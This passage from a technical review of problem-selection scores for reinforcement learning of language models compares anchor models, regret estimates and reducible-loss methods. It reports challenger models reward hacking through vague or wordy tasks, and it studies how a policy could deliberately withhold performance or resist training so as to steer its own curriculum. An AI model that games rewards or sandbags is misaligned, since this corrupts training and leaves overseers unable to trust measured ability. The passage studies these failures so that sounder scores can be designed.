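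These runs differ from Wei and colleagues' theory in that the published reward makes no exception for tasks the solver always fails. An unpredictable program could therefore earn the maximum reward without holding the solve rate at any particular level. All the runs also rewarded the challenger for the solver's failures, so they don't show how many ambiguous programs a challenger would have written without that reward. The experiment does show that such programs can ruin training and that running each program twice prevents most of the damage.

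### Vague tasks with middling grades

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of inflation. Its challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes an open-ended task about it, such as a summary or a plan. The solver doesn't see the article and has to search for information. A frozen copy of the starting model acts as judge, drawing up a list of criteria from the article and grading each answer by the share of criteria it meets. The challenger's reward is highest when the average grade is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1. The challenger gets no reward unless the judge first finds that the task refers to things the solver can identify and look up, and that it concerns the article.

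Kwan and colleagues removed the two checks in a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. For two rounds of training the results stayed close to those of the full method. In the third round they split:

| Version | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.7 |
| Three rounds with the checks | 43.1 |
| Three rounds without the checks | 37.4 |

Without the checks, the challenger drifted to generic tasks that ignored the article but still received middling grades. Those grades earned it a high reward while the tasks grew more alike and the solver lost all its gains. An audit of benchmark results alone after two rounds would probably have found nothing wrong.

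The reward formula helps explain why the challenger is rewarded for vague tasks. With 0/1 rewards, an average of 0.5 means maximum variance, but graded rewards can average 0.5 with no variance. If every answer to a vague question meets half the criteria, the challenger collects its full reward even though the grades provide no training signal. A reward based on the measured spread of the grades would fix this particular problem.

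Removing the incentive has a downside too. When Kwan and colleagues froze the challenger after the first round, the solver gained 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when the challenger kept learning. The solver's average grade rose to 0.71 because the tasks had become too easy, whereas it stayed near 0.5 with the learning challenger.

### R-Zero and the attempts to repair it

R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025) uses neither documents nor an answer key. A challenger model invents questions, a solver model answers each one several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. The challenger's reward is 1 − 2|s − ½|, where s is the share of answers that match the most common one, minus a penalty for repetition. Before that penalty, the reward is highest when half the solver's answers match the most common one, whether the question is hard, ambiguous or nonsense.

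Performance under R-Zero rises for two to four rounds and then stalls or falls. Two papers trace this to different changes. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 79% to 63%, so the solver was training on more and more wrong labels. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the variety of the questions, measured from pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. Yu and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which the challenger learned to write wordy questions because they look both varied and difficult. They infer this from the trends and did not test whether length alone raised the reward.

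R-Zero's repetition penalty groups the questions in a batch by overlapping wording and penalises large groups. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty went down during training while actual repetition went up. The challenger reused ideas from earlier rounds, which the penalty didn't cover, and restated the same problems in new words. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels can share almost no vocabulary and still need the same equations. This is the closest observed behaviour to tunnel vision, although *R-Diverse* did not show the challenger adjusting a single kind of difficulty to hold the solve rate steady.

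Four groups have proposed repairs, each aimed at a different weakness:

- Yu and colleagues show the challenger up to five human-written examples at a time, drawn from 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000, and train the solver on questions of middling difficulty from both sources.
- Li and colleagues keep a memory of all past questions. They translate each question into a short program that solves it and penalise similarity between programs, not between wordings.
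- Liu and colleagues have the challenger take both the question and its answer from a document that the solver can't see.
- Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, replace the majority vote with a judge model that trains alongside the other two.

All four tested their repair on the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They used different benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

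| Repair | Untrained | R-Zero | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples, 5% (Yu and colleagues) | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| Memory and comparison by solution (Li and colleagues) | 42.6 | 49.1 | 52.6 |
| Documents (Liu and colleagues) | 35.8 | 39.5 | 44.9 |
| Judge that keeps learning (Chu and colleagues) | 44.9 | 49.6 | 54.4 |

Since every repair beat R-Zero, its decline probably has several causes, and a challenger exploiting its reward may be only one of them. Chu and colleagues' result is the hardest to explain by exploitation alone. They kept R-Zero's flawed penalty on overlapping wording, yet their solver improved through ten rounds, while R-Zero and *G-Zero* (2026), a variant for open-ended tasks, peaked after two. With the judge frozen, their solver stopped improving after about three rounds. This suggests that grading quality was the main limit, at least in their set-up. However,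 their judge began as a reward model trained outside the loop, so it added information that R-Zero lacked.

### Grounding problems in documents

Liu and colleagues' system, SPICE, deserves a closer look because its challenger is paid for reward variance itself. The reward is

exp(−(variance − 0.25)² / 0.02)

which is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time, 0.67 at a solve rate of 20%, and 0.04 for a silent group. An invalid question costs 0.1. One model plays both roles, and the eight answers that determine the challenger's reward also serve to train the solver.

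This system rewarded variance without failing, which suggests that such rewards don't always lead to inflation. Liu and colleagues checked by pairing checkpoints from different stages of training. Against a solver frozen at step 200, later challengers lowered the pass rate from 55% to 35%. Against a challenger frozen at step 200, later solvers raised it from 55% to 85%. The second result is the important one because questions whose outcome depended on chance would have kept the pass rate where it was, so the solver must have been learning from most of the questions it met.

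They also compared four challenger rewards within the same system. The variance reward averaged 44.9, R-Zero's reward 43.6, a simple rule that accepts any mixed group 41.4, and *Absolute Zero*'s reward 40.7. In a separate comparison, training with documents reached 43.9 and training without them 40.7, so the source of the problems made about as much difference as the choice of reward.

Documents alone are not enough, though. The challenger in SCOPE also had documents, but it stopped using them once nothing checked whether it did. SPICE requires the answer to come from the document, so the question depends on something the model doesn't control. This works only for questions with a definite answer.

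More recent work revisits the reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) calls R-Zero's formula an unreliable guide for teaching tool use, because a solver's confusion about a problem doesn't show that a tool would help. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the challenger based on where a task moves the solver rather than on the solve rate, and *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards it for disagreement among several solvers.

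### Scores that missed with nobody pushing

A score can also be wrong when no learner benefits from the error. In the best-documented example, Rutherford and colleagues examined regret estimates used in environment design and found that they tracked the agent's success rate instead of regret.

One of them, called Maximum Monte Carlo, shows how this can happen. It takes the highest return the agent has achieved on a level and subtracts the return that the agent's value network predicts, averaged over the steps of an attempt. Suppose success is worth 1. On a maze the agent has mastered, the highest return is 1, so if the network predicts only 0.7, the score is 0.3. On a maze the agent has never solved, the highest return is 0, so a prediction of 0.2 gives a score of −0.2. The estimate ranks the mastered maze higher, even though its true regret is 0 and the unsolved maze's true regret is 1 if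 it has a solution.

The other estimate, positive value loss, averages the amount by which results exceed the network's predictions. In unpredictable levels, some results keep exceeding those predictions however long the agent trains, so this score can go on favouring levels from which the agent has nothing left to learn.

Selecting levels by regret worked in settings simple enough to compute regret exactly. When regret had to be estimated, the leading methods did no better than choosing levels at random on navigation tasks with several robots. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the estimates fail because of poor value predictions, since their robots see only a small part of their surroundings. They replaced the estimates with p(1−p) and also changed the test. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, rather than using a few hand-made mazes, and measured each agent on the ones it handled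 worst, so that an agent couldn't look good by mastering easy levels.

### Deliberate withholding

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models to resist reinforcement learning on chosen tasks, and some of them did resist it. However, this behaviour was trained in deliberately, and its purpose was to keep a capability from surfacing, not to change a selection score. The researchers also tested frontier models without this training. Given enough information about their situation, these models could reason about holding back, but they lacked the tendency to act on that reasoning.

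Neither Jang and colleagues nor any of the self-play teams report a policy that spontaneously lowered its own results to change what it would train on next. Such a policy would have been hard to detect in most of these experiments, because they record pass rates and benchmark scores, which look the same whether a policy holds back on a problem or has difficulty solving it.

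## What does a frozen or outside model buy, and what does it cost?

A policy influences its selection score through its own results, so the most direct safeguard is to score problems with the results of a model outside the training loop, called an *anchor model*. The anchor can be a copy of the policy saved before training, a smaller model, or a model trained on data set aside for it. If the score depends only on the anchor, nothing the policy does during training can change it.

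In exchange, the score describes the anchor instead of the current policy. Suppose the anchor is the policy's starting checkpoint. A problem whose solve rate has risen from 50% to 95% keeps its score of 0.25, although its current p(1−p) is 0.0475. A problem whose solve rate has risen from 5% to 50% keeps its score of 0.0475, although its current p(1−p) is 0.25. The frozen score therefore ranks these two problems in the wrong order. This error is called *staleness*, and it builds up as the policy moves away from the anchor.

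### The ratchet effect

Economists have studied a similar problem called the ratchet effect. Workers who beat their quota may get a higher one next time, so they hold back. A monopoly has much the same incentive if a regulator bases its price on its own costs, because cutting costs soon lowers the price. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms instead. A firm's own savings then don't lower its price, and in equilibrium every firm cuts costs to the socially efficient level. Shleifer's example of a very similar scheme is Medicare, the American public health insurer, which pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis.

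An anchor model takes the place of the identical firms, but the analogy is imperfect. Workers look ahead to the next quota, whereas the usual policy update doesn't account for future training problems. An anchor is also never identical to the policy. Shleifer's scheme extends to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, but here the relevant difference is how well the policy does on each problem, which a trainer can observe only by running the policy. Correcting the anchor for this difference makes the score depend on the policy's results again.

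### Choosing the data before training starts

The simplest arrangement is to score every problem once, choose the training set and keep it fixed. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind. A model answers each candidate question several times, and the pipeline computes pass rates and uncertainty measures. If the correct answers are known, it keeps questions within a range of pass rates and ranks them by uncertainty. It then writes the chosen questions to a file for the trainer. In one business application, safety training on 13% to 31% of the relevant data preserved the core safety measures.

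Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, select questions without using rewards. The starting checkpoint answers each question once, with no randomness, and the method measures how far the model's internal activations move between the start and end of its reasoning. It favours questions whose movements are large and differ from those of questions already chosen. A faulty checker can't distort the selection, because the method doesn't use one until training begins. The link between movement and learning is the weak point. Wu and colleagues present their theory as motivation for the measure, not a derivation of it, and rely on experiments in maths and medicine, where their method beat other training-free selection methods.

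A starting checkpoint protects the score only from changes during training. If the model already withholds on some problems when training begins, its checkpoint does too. Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning, and any score based on those models' starting checkpoints would have reflected that resistance. A separate anchor avoids this as long as it doesn't withhold in the same way.

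### An anchor as a first guess

Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, use a separate anchor and then let the policy's results take over. Their experiments also include a version that stays frozen, so they give a rough price for freezing. The policy is a 7-billion-parameter maths model, and the anchor is a general model with 3 billion parameters from the same Qwen2.5 family. The method works as follows:

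1. The anchor answers each problem 16 times, and the checker gives its pass rate, a.
2. The trainer turns a into a prior, an initial estimate of the policy's pass rate that includes how uncertain it is. The prior is a Beta distribution with parameters α = 4a + 0.001 and β = 4(1−a) + 0.001. It therefore counts as about four observations, even though it comes from 16 answers, because those answers describe a different model.
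3. The trainer computes each problem's expected chance of a mixed group, averaged over that distribution, and picks the eight problems with the highest values.
4. The policy makes eight rollouts on each chosen problem. The trainer adds the successes to α and the failures to β, updates the policy, and returns to step 3.

Averaging over the distribution matters because a pass rate estimated at 0.5 could really be close to 0 or 1. For groups of G rollouts, the average has the closed form

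1 − [α(α+1)…(α+G−1) + β(β+1)…(β+G−1)] / [m(m+1)…(m+G−1)], with m = α + β.

With eight rollouts, a problem the anchor solves 8 times out of 16 starts with a score of 0.89. The starting score is 0.72 for a problem it solves 4 times, 0.26 for one it solves once, and about 0.001 for one it never solves.

The policy can't change any of these starting scores, but it influences the scores from the first group onward. For example, the problem that starts at 0.89 falls to 0.68 if the policy solves it in all eight attempts, and rises to 0.97 if the policy solves it in only four. By then the policy has contributed eight observations and the anchor only four. How much weight the anchor should keep is a separate design choice. In the frozen version, the score stays at 0.89 in both cases.

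Sha and colleagues trained on 250 maths problems for 60 steps. The table gives averages over three runs. The third column shows how many of the 1,920 responses the policy generated in the first 30 steps fell in silent groups.

| How the trainer chose problems | Silent groups, first 10 steps | Responses in silent groups, first 30 steps | Final accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.9% | 749 | 54.5% |
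| Frozen prior only | 24.6% | 413 | 53.3% |
| Policy's results only | 20.4% | 309 | 52.8% |
| Prior plus policy's results | 13.8% | 280 | 56.1% |

Of the 80 groups in the first ten steps, about 30 were silent with random choice, 20 with the frozen prior, and 11 with the full method. The frozen prior achieved a little over half of the full method's improvement over random choice.

That probably overstates the loss from freezing. The frozen version drew problems at random from the top half of its ranking, while the full method always took the top eight, so part of the gap comes from a looser selection rule. Three runs is also a small sample. Sha and colleagues did sixteen runs only for the two versions that learn from the policy's results, not for the frozen or random ones. In those runs, adding the prior cut early silent groups from 23.8% to 10.6%.

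The differences in accuracy are too small to interpret, because the three frozen runs alone ranged from 47.6% to 58.0%. In the sixteen-run comparison, the prior changed average accuracy by 0.7 points, well within the variation between runs. The early advantage also faded. Over all 60 steps, the method wasted more responses with the prior than without it, 968 against 885. With a pool of 1,200 problems and 200 steps, it wasted about 17% fewer with the prior, although individual runs overlapped.

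### Where the anchor goes wrong

Sha and colleagues also measured reference pass rates with 32 samples per problem. By that measure, 76 of the 250 problems had more than an 80% chance of giving a mixed group, which means a pass rate between roughly 18% and 82%. The anchor failed all 16 attempts on 8 of these useful problems and passed all 16 on another 13, so those 21 problems started at the bottom of the ranking.

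In the full method, many of the misplaced problems later entered the top half as the scores of other problems fell. One recorded run had used 69 of the 76 useful problems by step 30. In the frozen version, the scores couldn't change. The anchor gave a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1 to 118 problems, which left 132 others to fill the 125 places in the top half. None of the 21 misplaced problems could therefore be selected at any point in the run. Freezing does more harm here than the silent groups show, because a mistake about a problem can't be discovered in training if the problem is never used.

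The anchor is better at separating very easy problems from very hard ones than at ordering those in between. Its ranking correlated at 0.62 with the reference pass rates over the whole pool, but at only 0.38 among the 76 useful problems. A larger anchor didn't help much. The early share of silent groups stayed between 10% and 11.3% with anchors of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, in two runs each. A small anchor may therefore be enough for a first guess, at least within one model family.

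An outside model also doesn't correct for luck or a bad checker. If a checker passes half of the anchor's answers at random, the problem receives the highest score. Sha and colleagues note that the same answer-matching program graded the anchor's answers, determined the training rewards and graded the final tests, so its mistakes could bias all three in the same direction. A second checker for the anchor's answers would reduce that risk.

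The net compute depends on how often a trainer can reuse the anchor's responses. Scoring the 250 problems took 4,000 anchor responses. When Sha and colleagues combined their method with DAPO's filter, it saved about 875 policy responses per run, or 10.6%, with no change in average accuracy. If an anchor response takes half as much compute as a policy response, it takes three runs to save more compute than the scoring used.

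### Subtracting what another model can't learn

An outside model can also be used to correct the learner's results. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) introduced this idea for supervised learning, where a model learns to predict each training example's label. Earlier methods often chose examples with a high loss, meaning that the model gave the example's label a low probability, but wrongly labelled examples also have a high loss.

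Their method, reducible holdout loss selection or RHO-LOSS, first trains a second model on held-out data, which the main model doesn't train on. It then scores each example by

score = (loss of the current model) − (loss of the held-out model)

and trains on the highest scores in each batch of candidates. If the held-out model predicts a label well without having seen the example, the label fits a pattern that other data can teach. If both models do badly, the label is probably wrong or ambiguous.

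Some made-up numbers show what the subtraction removes. The loss is the negative natural log of the probability a model assigns to the label.

| Example | Current model: probability (loss) | Held-out model: probability (loss) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable, not yet learned | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.80 (0.22) | 2.08 |
| Already learned | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.22) | −0.17 |
| Wrong label | 0.01 (4.61) | 0.01 (4.61) | 0 |
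| Already learned, but withheld | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.80 (0.22) | 2.08 |

The wrong label had the highest loss, but the subtraction reduces its score to zero. The withheld example gets the same score as one the model hasn't learned yet. The held-out model correctly marks the example as learnable, but the first term still comes from the learner, and it is the same whether the learner is unable or withholding.

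In one respect, this score is easier to influence than p(1−p). Withholding can raise p(1−p) only on problems the policy solves more than half the time, whereas any increase in loss raises this score by the same amount, however well the model was doing before. But the score rises only as much as the training loss does, and each update on the example pushes that loss back down.

The experiments confirm the claim about noise. When Mindermann and colleagues gave 10% of examples a random label, choosing by loss alone picked far more corrupted examples than random choice did, while RHO-LOSS picked fewer. They also tested each half of the formula separately. The table shows final accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing photographs from the web with many wrong labels.

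| Data | Current loss only | Held-out loss only | Random | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 60 | 87 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% random labels | 28 | 62 | 85 | 91 |
| Clothing-1M | 65 | 48 | 70 | 72 |

The held-out loss column gives results for a score that ignores the learner completely. The learner can't influence this score, but selecting examples by it does much worse than random choice on all three datasets. It favors examples that were easy for the held-out model and can't drop them once the learner has mastered them. A frozen score based on p(1−p) should do less damage, since it at least starts with problems of middling difficulty. Even so, the result shows that a score isn't necessarily safe to use just because the learner can't influence it.

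The held-out model in RHO-LOSS is a compromise. The exact formula calls for a second model that has also trained on everything the current model has seen so far. Updating it continually would take a lot of compute, so Mindermann and colleagues train it once and freeze it. On an easy set of handwritten digits, they compared the rankings from successive shortcuts with a close approximation to the exact formula. The correlation was 0.76 before they froze the held-out model, 0.63 after, and 0.51 when they also made it smaller. Part of the decline arises because models trained on different selections of data become less alike. Freezing didn't reduce accuracy on any dataset they tested. It also keeps the current model from influencing both terms of the formula, though that wasn't their aim. An up-to-date second model would train on examples that the current model's loss had helped to choose.

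Later versions let the policy influence the reference model again. Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*, use reducible loss to decide which stored experiences an agent should train on again. They argue that a fixed held-out model makes little sense in reinforcement learning because the data change with the policy, so they replace it with a lagging copy of the agent's value network, which predicts future reward. An experience's score is the current network's loss minus the copy's loss. Noisy experiences score low because both networks predict them badly, while experiences the agent has forgotten score high because the older copy still predicts them well. A sudden, deliberate drop in performance would look just like forgetting, but it would raise the score only until the copy caught up and its loss rose too.

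*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) removes the second model. It puts held-out examples in the prompt of the language model being trained and uses the resulting loss as the second term. This takes less compute and keeps the score current, but both terms now come from the model being trained.

### A second agent as the yardstick

In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent to the subtraction is the gap between two agents' returns on the same task. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, built a method called PAIRED around it. The method trains three models together: a protagonist, which is the agent the designers care about, an antagonist, which attempts the same levels, and a generator, which builds them. The generator's reward is an estimate of regret:

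regret ≈ (antagonist's return) − (protagonist's return)

Suppose that solving a maze is worth 1, and the generator earns the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. An impossible maze gives 0 − 0 = 0, and a maze that both agents have mastered gives 1 − 1 = 0. Only a maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't gives 1. If faster solutions score higher, the generator does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, because the antagonist finishes it sooner. Using the difference in scores removes the incentive to build impossible levels, which generators tend to build when they are rewarded simply for making an agent fail.

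In the original tests, PAIRED's protagonist solved two hand-made mazes that none of the agents had seen in 40% and 18% of trials. An agent trained against a generator that only tried to make it fail solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and an agent trained on random mazes solved neither.

The protagonist still controls half of the score. If it fails a maze that it could solve, regret rises by 1 and it loses a reward of 1. Complete failure gives the highest score, whereas under p(1−p) it gives the lowest. With an update like GRPO, a protagonist that failed every attempt at a problem would keep that problem at the top of the ranking, but training wouldn't correct the failures, because a group of attempts that all fail gives no learning signal. Dennis and colleagues used PPO and don't report that the protagonist failed deliberately.

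PAIRED's method of estimating regret also reintroduces the effect of luck. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. On a level where every attempt succeeds with probability one half, the antagonist's best of four attempts succeeds 94% of the time, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 even though neither agent has anything to learn there. Comparing the two agents' averages would bring that figure to zero, but would reward the generator less reliably for hard but solvable levels.

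### When the yardstick trains with the generator

An antagonist that learns avoids staleness, but it isn't independent of the problem generator. PAIRED rewards both for higher regret. The antagonist can raise regret only by doing better, which is harmless in itself, but the generator can build levels that suit the antagonist and keep the protagonist behind. Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if all three models reach an equilibrium in which the antagonist and generator jointly respond as well as possible, though real training may never reach that equilibrium.

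*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports such a failure in a car-racing game. The protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and never caught up. After about two million training steps, the tracks became much simpler, but the antagonist still did well on them and the protagonist didn't, so the generator kept earning its reward. After five million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks, though the antagonist had learned to with the same algorithm and data.

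The regret was real and the tracks were learnable in principle, so this isn't quite inflation. The mistake was assuming that the protagonist could learn whatever the antagonist had learned, starting from where it was. Mediratta and colleagues address this by having the protagonist imitate the antagonist as well as learn from reward. A high score then leads to a demonstration of the missing skill, not just more failed attempts.

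Another option is to break the alliance, which Dennis and colleagues tried in two ways. In one version, the better of two agents on each level serves as the antagonist. The other compares the best agent in a larger population with the average. They proved that, at any equilibrium without the alliance, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. Neither version produced more complex behaviour than the original, although agents trained with either one still learned to solve difficult mazes.

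Freezing the antagonist would completely remove its link to the generator, but it would also limit the curriculum. Once the protagonist matched the frozen agent on every level, no level would have positive regret, so regret would no longer favor harder levels. An anchor's pass rates have a similar limit, because problems that the anchor always fails look useless even after the policy becomes able to learn from them.

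### Offline against online filtering

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the most direct comparison between frozen and current scores. Bae, Hong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem. All their filters kept problems with a pass rate between 20% and 80%. The offline filters measured the pass rate once before training, with either the starting checkpoint or a separate 7-billion-parameter model. The online filter measured the current policy's pass rate at every step and kept sampling until the batch was full.

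| Source of the pass rates | Average over five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No filter | 26.3 |
| Starting checkpoint, once | 26.3 |
| Separate 7B model, once | 28.4 |
| Current policy, every step | 29.8 |

The starting checkpoint gave no benefit on average, while the separate model gave 60% of the online filter's gain. Ordering the offline problems by difficulty made little difference, with averages of 26.7 for the checkpoint and 27.8 for the separate model.

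By these figures, keeping the policy out of the selection score lowers the benchmark average by 1.4 points with the better anchor. That estimate is fragile, because nearly half of the gap comes from AIME, where the two methods appear to differ by a single question. On another benchmark, MinervaMath, the outside model's filter scored 24.3 and the online filter 20.5. The choice of thresholds matters about as much as whether the pass rates are current. An online filter that removed only silent groups averaged 27.3, less than the outside model's offline filter, which kept a narrower range.

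Bae and colleagues also checked how staleness develops by saving the batches chosen by the online filter and measuring how hard those problems were for several fixed models. The average failure rate of the policy in training stayed near 50% throughout, as intended, but later batches became steadily harder for the starting checkpoint. The problems were easier for the separate model than for the starting checkpoint, but harder than for the fully trained policy.

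The separate model may have made the better anchor because its ability lay between the policy's starting and end points, so its pass rates described a stage the policy would pass through during training. The starting checkpoint's pass rates were accurate only at the beginning. An anchor somewhat stronger than the initial policy may therefore be the best choice for a score that has to last a whole run. But Bae and colleagues tested only one outside model, so they can't tell whether its strength or some other difference made it the better anchor.

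Even scores based on the policy's own results go stale if a trainer stores them for too long. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) points out that, on a large dataset, the policy can improve substantially before training returns to the same question, which makes the recorded accuracy out of date. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) tracks how problems move between classes of usefulness during training and also concludes that old labels go stale. A trainer who uses stored results therefore accepts some staleness without gaining an outside model's independence from the policy.

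How much staleness matters depends on how much selection helps. *DARE* (2026) finds that difficulty estimates become inaccurate as the policy changes, but also that filtering alone does little for final accuracy. If so, the errors in a frozen score mainly waste rollouts and do little harm to final accuracy. That agrees with Sha and colleagues' results, where the number of silent groups differed widely but final accuracy hardly did. Bae and colleagues found a larger effect on accuracy, so the harm probably varies with the data and the length of the run.

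## How can a score follow the policy without being steered by it?

A score needs the policy's results to stay current, but if it uses only the latest rollouts, the policy can change the score just by changing its behavior. A trainer can limit this influence by giving the policy's results less weight, pooling them across problems, taking them from separate rollouts, or checking them against other judges.

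### Giving the policy less weight

Suppose an anchor model solves a problem at rate a, and the trainer counts that as m observations, as ThinkPrior does with m = 4. After n rollouts by the policy, the estimated pass rate is

w × (policy's observed pass rate) + (1 − w) × a, with w = n/(n + m)

One group of eight rollouts gives the policy two thirds of the weight when m = 4 and one fifth when m = 32.

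The best weight depends on how wrong each source is likely to be. Let D be the typical gap between the anchor's pass rate and the policy's true one, which is the staleness. The policy's observed rate has a sampling variance of p(1−p)/n, and something such as withholding or a run of crashes may also shift it by a typical amount Δ. If the anchor's errors average zero and are independent of the policy's, the expected squared error is

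(1−w)² D² + w² [p(1−p)/n + Δ²]

which is smallest at

w = D² / (D² + p(1−p)/n + Δ²)

For a problem near p = 0.5 with eight rollouts and no such shift, the right prior is worth 4 rollouts if the anchor is typically off by 25 percentage points, and 32 if it is typically off by only 9. If the trainer also expects shifts of 25 points, the best prior for the less accurate anchor rises from 4 to 12. The larger prior gives modest protection for a small loss of accuracy. It raises the typical error from 14 to 17 points when nothing shifts the results, and lowers it from 22 to 19 points when something does.

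A heavy prior also has a side effect, which we can see by computing p(1−p) from the blended estimate after one group, for a problem that both the anchor and the policy can solve 95% of the time.

| Policy's results | No prior | Prior worth 4 | Prior worth 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 right | 0 | 0.016 | 0.038 |
| 4 of 8 right | 0.250 | 0.228 | 0.120 |
| 0 of 8 right | 0 | 0.216 | 0.182 |

The prior worth 32 halves the effect of an even split, but it also produces a high score when the policy fails every attempt at a problem the anchor usually solves. Without a prior, the score would be zero. With it, the anchor's successes and the policy's failures average out to a middling pass rate, so the score would climb to 0.249 after four groups of failures and still be 0.198 after ten. The policy would have to give up nearly all its reward on the problem to raise the score this way, but GRPO couldn't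 correct the failures, because the advantages are all zero when every attempt in a group fails. A trainer could set aside any such problem and inspect it before using it again.

The policy's weight in the score also grows with each visit. Even if the prior counts as 32 results, four groups of eight results bring the policy's weight to one half. To keep it lower, the trainer has to discount old results, which also reduces the influence of outdated ones.

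### Why refitting isn't enough

A trainer might instead learn the weight from data, by checking how well the score predicts later progress and refitting from time to time. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain why this gives manipulable data too much weight. In their model, a decision maker such as a bank sees a number x and wants to estimate a person's true quality η. People raise x in proportion to the weight β that the bank gives it:

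x = η + κβγ

Here γ is a person's gaming ability and κ is how easy x is to manipulate in general. If everyone had the same γ, the bank could subtract the effect of gaming. x becomes less informative because γ varies, so a high x may mean either high quality or skilful gaming.

The example compares three weights. A naive bank fits its rule to data from before anyone had a reason to game it, and gets β = 1. A bank that keeps refitting settles at 0.7, where the rule best fits the data it produces. The best rule has a lower weight, say 0.6. People game less at that weight, so the new data would justify about 0.75, and the bank has to commit to keeping the lower weight anyway. The lower weight is better because a small reduction from 0.7 barely worsens the fit but immediately reduces gaming.

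In the example, if quality and gaming ability are independent, the squared error as a share of the variance in quality is (1−β)² + kβ⁴, where k combines κ with the spread of γ. Refitting settles at β = 0.7, which implies k = 0.87. The error is then 0.87 under the naive rule, 0.30 after refitting, and 0.27 at the best weight of 0.61. Refitting therefore brings most of the improvement, and committing to the best weight adds a little more.

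This model fits a challenger that is rewarded for a high score, because the challenger responds to the weight. An ordinary policy has no such incentive, and the staleness calculation is more useful for crashes and other accidents.

### Putting a price on each input

Using one weight for all of a learner's data is crude if some inputs are much easier to manipulate than others. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured those differences in a field experiment in Kenya. They built an app that recorded how people used their smartphones, much as digital lenders do to set credit limits, and ran the experiment in two phases.

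In the first phase, participants received a different challenge each week. A typical one paid 3 shillings for every text sent in the evening, up to 1,000 shillings. The researchers drew the rate at random, sometimes making it negative, and included weeks with no incentive. They used people's responses to the different rates to work out how costly each behaviour was to change. In the model, a person shifts a behaviour by its weight divided by its cost. Björkegren and colleagues' August 2026 online appendix lists the costs in cents per squared action: 0.03 for a text sent, 0.48 for a call made, 1.11 for a call received, and 1.93 for a call with someone outside one's contacts. A reward of one cent per action would therefore lead to about 30 extra texts but only two extra calls made.

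In the second phase, the app paid people if it guessed from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. Some people faced a standard prediction rule and others a rule that took the costs into account. Some also saw the formula. Showing people the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23%, but reduced the performance of the cost-adjusted rules by only 9.3%.

The adjustment costs little when nobody is gaming. For income, the fitted model predicts these typical errors, in dollars:

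| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.57 | 3.88 |
| Adjusted, with costs guessed from a survey | 3.58 | 3.64 |
| Adjusted, with costs measured by experiment | 3.58 | 3.59 |

Even rough cost estimates from hypothetical survey questions gave about four fifths of the benefit. However, disclosing a rule that predicted intelligence made almost no difference to any version of it. Ordinary regularisation, which shrinks all weights to prevent overfitting, isn't a substitute, because it keeps the most predictive input even when that input is easy to manipulate.

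The inputs to a selection score also differ in how much reward a policy must give up to influence them. A policy can pass a mixed-group filter while giving up little reward, but it can't change an anchor's pass rate at all. These differences are derived from algebra and cover only lost reward. A trainer could measure how easily each input can be influenced by following the approach of Björkegren and colleagues, rewarding copies of the policy for raising one input at a time and recording how far each input moves.

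### Separating difficulty from ability

A problem's pass rate combines two things that change at different speeds. The policy's ability can shift within a few dozen steps, while the problem's difficulty relative to similar problems barely changes. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, published in November, estimate the two separately. Their model is

log-odds of success on problem i at step t = z_i · θ_t − b_i

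The vector z_i describes which skills the problem needs. It has 32 coordinates, which the method computes once from the problem's text with a frozen encoder. The vector θ_t is the policy's current ability in each skill, and b_i is the problem's own difficulty. Each training step works as follows:

1. The trainer shrinks the previous ability estimate to 82% of its value and increases its uncertainty, so that old evidence fades quickly.
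2. It predicts every candidate's pass rate from z_i, θ and b_i, and scores the candidate by its chance of giving a mixed group, plus a bonus if the prediction is uncertain.
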